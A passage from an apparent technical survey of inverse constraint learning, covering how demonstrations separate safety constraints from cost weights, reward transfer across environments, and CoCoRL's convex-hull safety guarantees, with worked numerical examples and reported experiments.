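If the safe set is convex and the demonstrations are exact, the true weights always pass the convex-hull test. The hull lies inside the safe set, so where a choice touches a real limit, the hull's sides at that point can together reproduce the limit's push. Other weights may pass too. Suppose the real limit is the disc x² + y² ≤ 5 and the true weights are equal. For targets of (4, 2), (2, 4) and (1, 1), the demonstrator chooses the same three points as before. Any ratio of the weights from 1/2 to 2 now fits, and the candidate x + y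 ≤ 3 forbids some safe points, such as (1.55, 1.55).

An obstacle in the middle of the space is a more serious problem because the convex hull of paths that pass it on both sides covers the obstacle. No candidate constraint can then account for the detours, so the learner has to attribute them to the cost weights or to errors in the demonstrator's execution.

Restricting the constraints can also make the calculation easier by removing products of unknowns from the stationarity condition. *KKT-Based Inverse Optimal Control with Unknown Inequality Constraints and Cost Weights* (Wang, Ayusawa and colleagues, 2025) first approximates the unknown constraints with a convex hull. The constraint gradients are then known, so the stationarity condition is linear in the remaining unknowns.

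Because the hull may not match the real limit, Wang and colleagues minimise the errors in stationarity and complementary slackness instead of requiring them to be zero. This allows a state at the real limit to have a positive multiplier even if it lies slightly away from the hull. They report that the method reliably recovered the constraints and weights from noisy data for a two-jointed robot arm.

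Other methods handle the products differently. *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization* (Papadimitriou and Li, 2023) assumes that the constraints are affine and minimises the KKT errors by alternating between groups of unknowns, a search that can get stuck at a solution that isn't the best one. *Inverse Optimization via Learning Feasible Regions* (Ren et al., 2025) shows that learning a permitted region becomes a convex or mixed-integer linear program if the family of regions is restricted enough, though the easier calculation is no evidence that the true region belongs to that family.

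### Changing the environment or the discount factor

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that data from the same environment can't remove the ambiguity from potential shaping, however rich the data are. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions.

Cao and colleagues trace the ambiguity to how an agent's choices combine immediate rewards with the value of future states. Observing an agent act on the same reward with a different discount factor can separate the two.

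Suppose option A's reward is 1 lower than option B's today but 2 higher tomorrow. For an agent with a discount factor of 0.9, A's net advantage is −1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8. If the agent's entropy bonus has a strength of 1, it chooses A 69% of the time. The learner can infer the advantage of 0.8 from this percentage, but A would have the same advantage if its reward were 0.8 higher today and equal to B's tomorrow. For a second agent with a discount factor of 0.5, the advantage is −1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0, so it chooses A half the time. The advantage differs by 0.8 between the agents and the discount factor differs by 0.4, so tomorrow's reward difference must be 0.8 / 0.4 = 2, and today's must be −1.

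The general argument uses the earlier formula for the reward, in which v(s) was an arbitrary number for each state. Two agents with the same reward provide two versions of the formula. Subtracting one from the other eliminates the reward:

β log(π₁(a|s)/π₂(a|s)) = v₂(s) − v₁(s) + γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)] − γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)].

The policies on the left are known, and the equation holds for every state and action. In the grid with 36 states and four actions, this gives 144 equations for the 72 unknown values of v₁ and v₂. Cao and colleagues prove that, if the two environments differ enough, the equations either have no solution or determine the reward up to an added constant. The environments may differ in their discount factors, in how actions affect the next state, or both.

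They differ enough if every change to v₁ and v₂ that cancels out of the equations shifts at least one of them by the same amount in every state. Changing the discount factor doesn't make them differ enough if the actions don't affect the next state.

Even when the condition holds, small measurement errors can make the estimate very inaccurate. With discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, the advantage of option A would change by only 0.02. An error of 0.02 in measuring that change could move the estimate of tomorrow's difference from 2 to 0 or 4. Cao and colleagues warn that the equations must be well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the policies cause only small errors in the answer.

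A single environment is sometimes enough. An agent with a deadline may act differently as time runs out, and this can provide the necessary variation if the reward stays the same over time and the final reward is known. Cao and colleagues show that the learner can identify the reward up to a constant if it depends only on the state, the transitions are deterministic, and all the states are linked. Two states are linked if different actions can lead to them from the same state, or if a chain of such pairs connects them.

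These results assume that no constraint applies and that the agent takes every action with positive probability. An absolute ban violates the second assumption. A limit on an average violates the first and can make a shared reward look different in each environment. In the earlier example with two actions, the apparent reward difference was 1.10 under the 75% limit, but it would be 0.41 under a 60% limit.

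A learner that didn't know about the limits would find no single reward that fits both policies. It could conclude that something else had changed, but it couldn't tell whether that was a limit or the reward. If the multiplier happened to be the same in both environments, one reward would fit both policies, but it would be r − ξ*Ψ, which includes the constraint's penalty.

### Sharing a constraint across tasks

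In the two-number example, the learner could determine the boundary of a half-plane from the choices (2, 1) and (1, 2) alone, before learning the weights.

*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar result for constrained Markov decision processes in which several tasks share one safety constraint. The boundary is again flat, but in the space of occupancy measures. If the learner has as many distinct optimal policies as there are state-action pairs, and the constraint prevents each policy from earning a higher reward, their occupancy measures determine the boundary. In the grid with 36 states and four actions, this would take 144 expert policies, none of which could be a mixture of the others.

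The formula for the boundary doesn't contain the rewards, so in principle a learner could use it without knowing them, if it could confirm in some other way that the constraint was binding for each expert. Kim and colleagues don't pursue this. They consider the conditions very strong and call constraint recovery "a red herring on realistic problems".

One method assumes the learner knows the reward for each task. It searches for a constraint that penalises the high-reward behaviour the experts avoided, and lets the penalty's multiplier differ between tasks. A single penalty would not be enough because the multiplier of a shared limit changes with the task.

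Kim and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for this method, which holds even if the method doesn't find the true constraint. If new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks, and there are enough training tasks, a policy that obeys the learned constraint is on average almost as safe as the experts and earns almost as much reward. The number of training tasks needed grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes four times as many tasks.

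One test used a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls, but the experts treated this as unsafe. A network trained on one task learned false walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Training ten separate networks and combining their outputs didn't work either. A single network trained on all ten tasks recovered most of the maze.

The extra tasks helped because the robot used corridors in them that it had no reason to enter in the first task. This resolved an ambiguity about the constraint, but separating the constraint from the cost still depends on knowing the rewards.

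*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* relies on differences between experts instead of known rewards. It assumes that all the experts obey the same hard constraints but belong to groups with different reward weights. The method estimates which group each demonstration belongs to, adjusts each group's weights to match its behaviour, and then searches for new constraints among the states that no expert visited.

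If one group prefers short routes and another prefers quiet ones, a place that both avoid is more likely to be out of bounds than one that only the first group avoids. The argument is weaker when the groups share a preference. If both dislike walking through nettles, they will avoid a patch of nettles whether or not it is forbidden.

### Dividing a reward into a task and a remainder

Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, also do without a known reward, but they require a known list of features that can make up the task's reward. Their method first uses inverse reinforcement learning to find an overall reward r, and then writes it as

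r = r_p + r_c,

where r_p is the task reward and r_c the remainder. The task reward may use only the listed features. The method chooses the r_p whose policy comes closest to the demonstrated behaviour, and treats whatever is left over as the constraint. For a new task, the user supplies a new task reward, and the method finds a new multiplier for r_c.

In one simulated test, a tray had to carry an object to a goal without tilting it by more than 15°. The learner saw 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object. The task reward could depend only on the positions of the tray and the goal, so the method had to attribute any effort to keep the object upright to a constraint. With new objects, it succeeded in up to 89.1% of trials, and its success rate was up to 72% higher than the next best method's. On a real robot arm, a constraint learned with a bar also worked for a T-shaped object.

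The comparison methods that assumed a known reward often learned constraints that still contained part of the original task. In a separate test with 100 simulated environments, the constraints from these methods correlated strongly with the true task reward, while the correlation for Jang and colleagues' method was close to zero.

The separation depends on the list of features, which Jang and colleagues choose by hand. In the two-number example, if the list includes x + y, a weight of 4 on that feature fully explains the choices (2, 1) and (1, 2) and leaves no constraint. Without x + y in the list, the same push ends up in the remainder, which the learner treats as a constraint. For the tray, the list is easy to defend because the object's angle has nothing to do with reaching the goal. But if the demonstrator also liked to move slowly, the method would include that preference in the constraint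 and apply it to every new task.

### Prior beliefs about rewards and constraints

A Bayesian learner can start with a probability for each combination of reward and constraint and update it as demonstrations arrive. For two explanations A and B and data D, Bayes' rule gives

P(A|D)/P(B|D) = P(D|A)/P(D|B) × P(A)/P(B).

If both explanations predict the data equally well, the first ratio on the right is 1 and the learner's beliefs don't change. A learner that assigns 80% probability to the ration and 20% to the price will still do so after seeing (2, 1) and (1, 2), and after any number of further demonstrations in which the ration's multiplier is 4. A single choice of (1, 1) for a target of (1, 1) would rule out the price.

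The prior can therefore strongly affect conclusions about safety. Suppose that, after seeing only the choice (2, 1), a learner considers every value of w₂/w₁ from 1 to 4 equally likely. The point (3, 0) is safe if the ratio is at least 2, so the learner gives it a 67% chance of being safe. If the learner instead considers every value of the ratio's logarithm equally likely, the chance is 50%. Both priors are reasonable ways to express ignorance, and the demonstration doesn't favor either.

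Park and colleagues' 2020 method is Bayesian in this sense. It assumes that each segment of a demonstration has a simple goal, and it infers the goals and constraints together. Its constraints keep each feature within the range seen in the demonstrations. Chaubey and colleagues argue that the method's flexible way of assigning parts of a demonstration to goals makes it hard to identify the constrained tasks accurately.

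The form of the constraints is also a strong assumption. For the choices (2, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 1), the observed ranges are 1 to 2 for both x and y, so the learner would permit (2, 2), which is unsafe, and forbid (0, 0), which is safe. Jang and colleagues included constraints of this form in their tray test. These constraints did about as well as two other established methods when the tasks resembled the demonstrations, but their success rate fell sharply with new objects.

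The usual preference for the smallest constraint works like a prior too, because it chooses among explanations that fit the demonstrations equally well.

A prior adds information if it rests on evidence from outside the demonstrations. A floor plan can show that a robot's detour went around a wall, and the highway code can show that a driver kept to 50 kilometres per hour because of a legal limit. This evidence gives the learner a reason to prefer the constraint as the explanation, which the demonstrations alone could not provide. The learner's conclusion is as reliable as the plan or the code.

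## Staying safe in new tasks without knowing the cost

Without outside evidence such as a floor plan, a learner may never find out whether a cost or a constraint explains a demonstrator's detour. This matters less when the learner only has to reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour in the same task than when it has to recover a reward that still leads to the right behaviour in a changed environment, or certify that a new plan is safe. A learner can reproduce the behaviour perfectly and still fail at both of these harder goals.

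### A penalty that fails in new tasks

In the two-number example, a penalty of 4(x + y) explained the choices (2, 1) and (1, 2) as well as the constraint x + y ≤ 3 did. With this penalty and the true weights of 1 and 2, a learner with a target of (a, b) minimises

(x − a)² + 2(y − b)² + 4(x + y),

and its best choice is always (a − 2, b − 1).

For a target of (6, 4), the learner chooses (4, 3), whose total of 7 is more than twice the limit. The demonstrator would stop at about (1.33, 1.67). For a target of (1, 1), the learner moves to (−1, 0), even though the constraint allows the target itself.

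Changing the penalty rate doesn't help. Keeping the learner within the limit at the new target of (6, 4) would require a penalty of about 9.3 per unit, which would make it retreat to about (−0.67, −0.33) in the original task. Penalizing only the excess over 3 would prevent the needless retreats, but the learner would have to know the limit already.

Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* that sometimes no single penalty can explain two tasks that share a constraint, even if the learner knows both rewards. In their example, an agent has two actions and may use each at most half the time, so it must choose each with probability 1/2. Two experts both do this, although one gets the same reward from both actions and the other gets 1 more from the second action. Without the constraint, an agent would choose this way only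 if both actions were equally rewarding after the penalty. The penalty would therefore have to be the same for both actions to explain one expert, but 1 higher for the second action to explain the other. An entropy bonus lets a penalty replace a constraint within one task, but it doesn't resolve this conflict between tasks.

### When a learned reward transfers

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) give an exact condition for a learned reward to transfer to new environments. They say that inverse reinforcement learning generalises to a set of environments if, in each environment, all the rewards the learner might have recovered lead to the same behaviour. Their theorem covers environments where actions have slightly different effects and the safety limits take any values, including ones so loose that they have no effect. The learned reward generalises to all of these environments if and only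 if the demonstrations determine the expert's reward up to an added constant.

The theorem assumes Slater's condition and a strictly convex regularisation, such as an entropy bonus, that makes the expert take every action with positive probability. It also requires that the safety costs are known and that the learner's class of rewards includes one for which the expert is optimal.

Adding a constant to the reward is harmless because every policy collects the same amount of it, but potential shaping is harmless only while the environment stays the same. Suppose the shaping subtracts 9 from the reward when an agent sets off towards a goal and adds a bonus of 10 when it arrives one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the bonus is worth 9 when the agent sets off, so the two cancel. If the agent reaches the goal only half the time in a new environment, the expected bonus is worth 4.5. The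 learned reward then includes a net penalty of 4.5 for setting off, which is absent from the expert's own reward.

This ambiguity always remains when there is more than one state and the reward is unrestricted, so the learned reward can't generalise in the theorem's sense. Demonstrations from sufficiently different environments or a suitable list of reward features can remove the ambiguity.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour used their grid of 36 states to test the part of the theorem about limits. The expert earned a reward in two cells and could spend at most 2% of its discounted time in each of two rectangles. After learning from the expert's exact behaviour, each learner had to predict what the expert would do without the limits.

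| Reward class | Did the learner use the constraints? | Behaviour error without limits | Loss in the expert's objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 features | Yes | 0.00000013 | Less than 10⁻¹² |
| 36 features | Yes | 0.021 | 0.0017 |
| 20 features | No | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| 36 features | No | 0.28 | 0.59 |

A behaviour error of 0.28 means the agent spends 14% of its time on the wrong combinations of state and action. The learner with this error used the richer class of rewards, which could account for more of the constraints' effect, but this helped only while the limits stayed the same.

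The theorem assumes that the learner knows the expert's policy exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows how badly a learner with limited data can do. In its example, the expert earns 1 per step in one of two states. The expert's actions have no effect in one training environment and a tiny effect in the other. In theory, exact policies from these two environments identify the reward up to a constant. But the opposite of the true reward explains the behaviour almost as well, so a learner with a finite sample could choose it. In a third environment, where the actions matter, this mistake loses about 4.81 in discounted reward, when earning 1 at every step would total 10. The paper therefore uses the angles between the training environments' ambiguities to measure how different the environments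 are, instead of only checking whether they differ.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, November 2026) lets the learner choose the environment for each new demonstration. The learner first cycles through all available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment that would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain and matter for transfer. The paper proves a bound on the worst shortfall in any available environment, which shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. In experiments, the method learned an equally transferable reward with up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives.

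That setting has no safety constraints, and the 2023 theorem assumes the safety costs are known. Even a perfectly transferred reward specifies only the robot's goal in a new task. If the safety limits are unknown, the robot needs another way to establish that its plan is safe.

### Certifying safety without a reward

Lindner and colleagues' method, Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL), learns constraints from expert demonstrations. The experts may have different, unknown rewards, but they share unknown limits on the expected totals of one or more safety costs. The learner has a list of features, such as whether a car is speeding or too close to another car, and assumes that each safety cost is a weighted sum of these features, with unknown weights.

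The method describes a policy π by its expected feature totals f(π), with later steps discounted. Each limit then has the form φ·f(π) ≤ ξ, where φ and ξ are unknown. Suppose two safe policies have feature totals of (0.1, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.2), and a new policy has (0.3, 0.4), which is midway between them. Then

φ·(0.3, 0.4) = ½φ·(0.1, 0.6) + ½φ·(0.5, 0.2) ≤ ½ξ + ½ξ = ξ.

The new policy is therefore safe, whatever the values of φ and ξ. The same argument works for a weighted average of any number of safe policies. Lindner and colleagues' main safety theorem is that every policy whose feature totals lie in the convex hull of the demonstrated totals is safe.

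This proof doesn't use the experts' rewards, so a wrong assumption about them can't invalidate it. But the guaranteed sets for uncertain cost weights are reliable only if the learner's range of possible weights includes the true ones.

To use the hull in a new task, the learner represents each of the hull's flat faces as a linear inequality. Each inequality acts as a limit on a safety cost, so existing algorithms for constrained reinforcement learning can maximise the new reward within the hull. Lindner and colleagues also prove that the hull is as large as it can safely be without further assumptions. Any policy outside it would violate some set of limits under which every demonstration is optimal. For example, the learner can't certify a policy with totals of (0.1, 0.2) as safe, because an unknown limit might require a minimum amount of some feature. It could do so if it knew that both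 features were harmful.

The same argument applies to the two-number example, with x and y as the features. The demonstrators' choices of (2, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 1) are the corners of a triangle of safe choices. In this table, the user supplies the target and the weights of 1 and 2 for each new task, and the learner picks the point in the triangle with the lowest cost.

| Target | Best choice under the true limit | Choice with the penalty 4(x + y) | Best choice in the triangle |
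|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| (6, 4) | (1.33, 1.67) | (4, 3) | (1.33, 1.67) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (−1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (−2, −1) | (1, 1) |

The triangle never leads to an unsafe choice. But for the target (0, 0), the learner stops at (1, 1) because no demonstrator has shown that smaller values are allowed.

### What optimal demonstrations add

The safety theorem holds as long as the demonstrations are safe, even if they are inefficient. Their optimality affects how well the learner can perform. If an expert's reward is linear in the features, its best policy usually lies at a corner of the true safe set. A learner that has seen all the corners that matter for new tasks loses no performance by staying in the hull of the demonstrations.

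Lindner and colleagues bound how many optimal demonstrations this takes when new rewards come from the same distribution as the experts' rewards. If the true safe set has ten corners, about 1,060 demonstrations are enough to keep the chance of any loss in a new task below 5%. The number of corners can grow quickly with the number of features.

They give a similar bound for noisy experts, but its proof assumes that an expert has a positive probability of choosing each corner exactly. That makes sense if experts choose from a finite list of policies. If policies can vary continuously, a noisy expert will almost never land exactly on a corner, so the loss should shrink towards zero but not reach it after a finite number of demonstrations.

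The learner also needs the expert to be optimal to prove that a policy is unsafe. An expert that is indifferent between all policies gives no evidence that any of them is forbidden. But suppose the expert with totals of (0.5, 0.2) is optimal for a linear reward and strictly prefers its own policy to one with totals of (0.1, 0.6). Continuing along the line from (0.1, 0.6) through (0.5, 0.2) leads to (0.7, 0), which this expert would like even more. Since the expert didn't choose a policy with those totals, any such policy must be unsafe.

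The learner has to estimate the feature totals from recorded trajectories, so it can guarantee safety only with high probability and within some margin. Halving the margin takes about four times as many recordings per policy. The learner can avoid the margin by certifying only the points that lie in the hull for every plausible value of the totals, but this smaller region may be empty. An unsafe demonstration would extend the hull beyond the true limits, no matter how many recordings the learner has.

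### Tests in grids and at a road junction

Lindner and colleagues tested CoCoRL in 100 random grids of 100 cells, each with 20 goals and limits on visits to ten cells. They compared it with three inverse reinforcement learning methods, including one that was given the experts' true rewards and learned only a shared penalty. None of the three learned safe policies. CoCoRL's policies were consistently safe, and their reward approached the highest possible for a safe policy as demonstrations accumulated.

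Another comparison method chose the best demonstrated policy for each new reward. It did exactly as well as CoCoRL with both the original goals and new ones, because a linear reward is always highest at a corner of the hull, and each corner is the feature totals of a demonstrated policy. When the grids changed so that actions no longer failed at random, this method became unsafe because the same policy produced different feature totals in the new grid. CoCoRL instead searched for a policy whose new totals stayed within the hull.

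The second test was a simulated four-way junction. Cars learned from drivers who turned left or right, and the cars then had to go straight on. With about 200 demonstrations, CoCoRL earned high rewards while obeying the limits. Cars trained by inverse reinforcement learning usually avoided crashes, since crashing also lowered their reward, but they broke limits that conflicted with the reward, such as the speed limit. They broke limits much more often when the learned penalty was applied to a new task. Lindner and colleagues suggest that the penalty was no longer the right size, as in the example with 4(x + y).

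Two aspects of the driving test made it easier to stay safe. First, the learner was told which four features could be subject to limits: speeding, driving too close, colliding and leaving the road. Second, when the search found no policy inside the hull, the car stopped before the junction and earned no reward, so some of CoCoRL's good safety record comes from cars that stopped. However, every policy the search did find inside the hull obeyed the true limits.

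Two papers apply similar geometry to language models. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) uses flat boundaries in a model's internal features to control its outputs without retraining it. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) examines whether flat boundaries are the best shape and finds suggestive evidence that a few of them are enough in its setting. These boundaries separate examples of safe and unsafe text, so CoCoRL's proof, which starts from safe behaviour alone, doesn't cover them.

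### Two paths around an obstacle

Averaging safe behaviour can seem dangerous. If one robot passes an obstacle on the left and another on the right, averaging their positions gives a path straight through it.

CoCoRL avoids the problem by averaging how often policies do things. A robot can toss a coin at the start and then follow either the left or the right path all the way. Neither path enters the obstacle, so the expected number of visits to it is ½ × 0 + ½ × 0 = 0. The robot doesn't need to remember the toss, because it can pick a path at random when it reaches the point where they divide and then continue along it.

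The argument depends on which features are used. Suppose the only feature is the robot's average sideways position, which is 0.2 for the left path and 0.8 for the right. A path through the obstacle could average 0.5, which is inside the hull. The theorem doesn't apply here because whether the robot is inside the obstacle isn't a weighted sum of its sideways positions.

If the features instead count visits to each cell of a grid, any policy in the hull can visit only cells that some demonstrator visited. It therefore avoids banned cells on every trip, even though the hull describes expected totals. Counting every cell is impractical for a car or a robot arm, whose states vary continuously, so the learner has to use fewer features and could miss a limit that they can't express.

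### Limits on averages and limits at every step

A limit on an expected total is weaker than a limit at every step. In the driving test, cars could be in a collision for at most 5% of their steps. A car that has no collisions on 96 trips out of 100 and is in a collision throughout the other four averages 4%, so it meets this limit. If the limit of 3 in the two-number example applied only to the expected value of x + y, the demonstrator could toss a coin to choose between totals of 1 and 5, which average 3.

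The difference disappears when the limit is zero and the safety cost can't be negative, because an expected total of zero then rules out any violation. But a learner can't confirm that the expected total is zero from a limited number of recordings. After 200 trips without a crash, the 95% upper confidence bound on the crash rate is still about 1.5% of trips.

Robots often need a constraint to hold at every step with probability one. Zhang and colleagues impose this requirement, but their main method needs a known reward. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, also assume observable rewards. Their method allows some risk of unsafe steps to avoid being too conservative.

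Even with a limit at every step, a state can be safe now and still lead to a violation, as when a car is too close to a wall to stop. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) therefore distinguishes states that satisfy the constraints now from states where a given policy will keep satisfying them.

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* infers which states are absolutely forbidden when the experts' reward weights are unknown. In its main example, 20 demonstrations came from two types of expert, one that preferred grass and one that preferred rocks, and neither could enter water. The method found the water cells but also marked some harmless cells as forbidden because no expert had visited them.

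Over 50 repetitions, the method found 95.5% of the forbidden cells on average, and 86.9% of the cells it marked were forbidden. Wrongly marking a safe cell may only cause a detour, but a planner could enter any forbidden cell the method missed. Treating all the experts as one type gave similar figures, 93.5% and 85.7%, so most of the accuracy didn't depend on separating their preferences. Both types of expert also had negative reward weights for water, so their dislike of water could explain at least part of why they avoided it.
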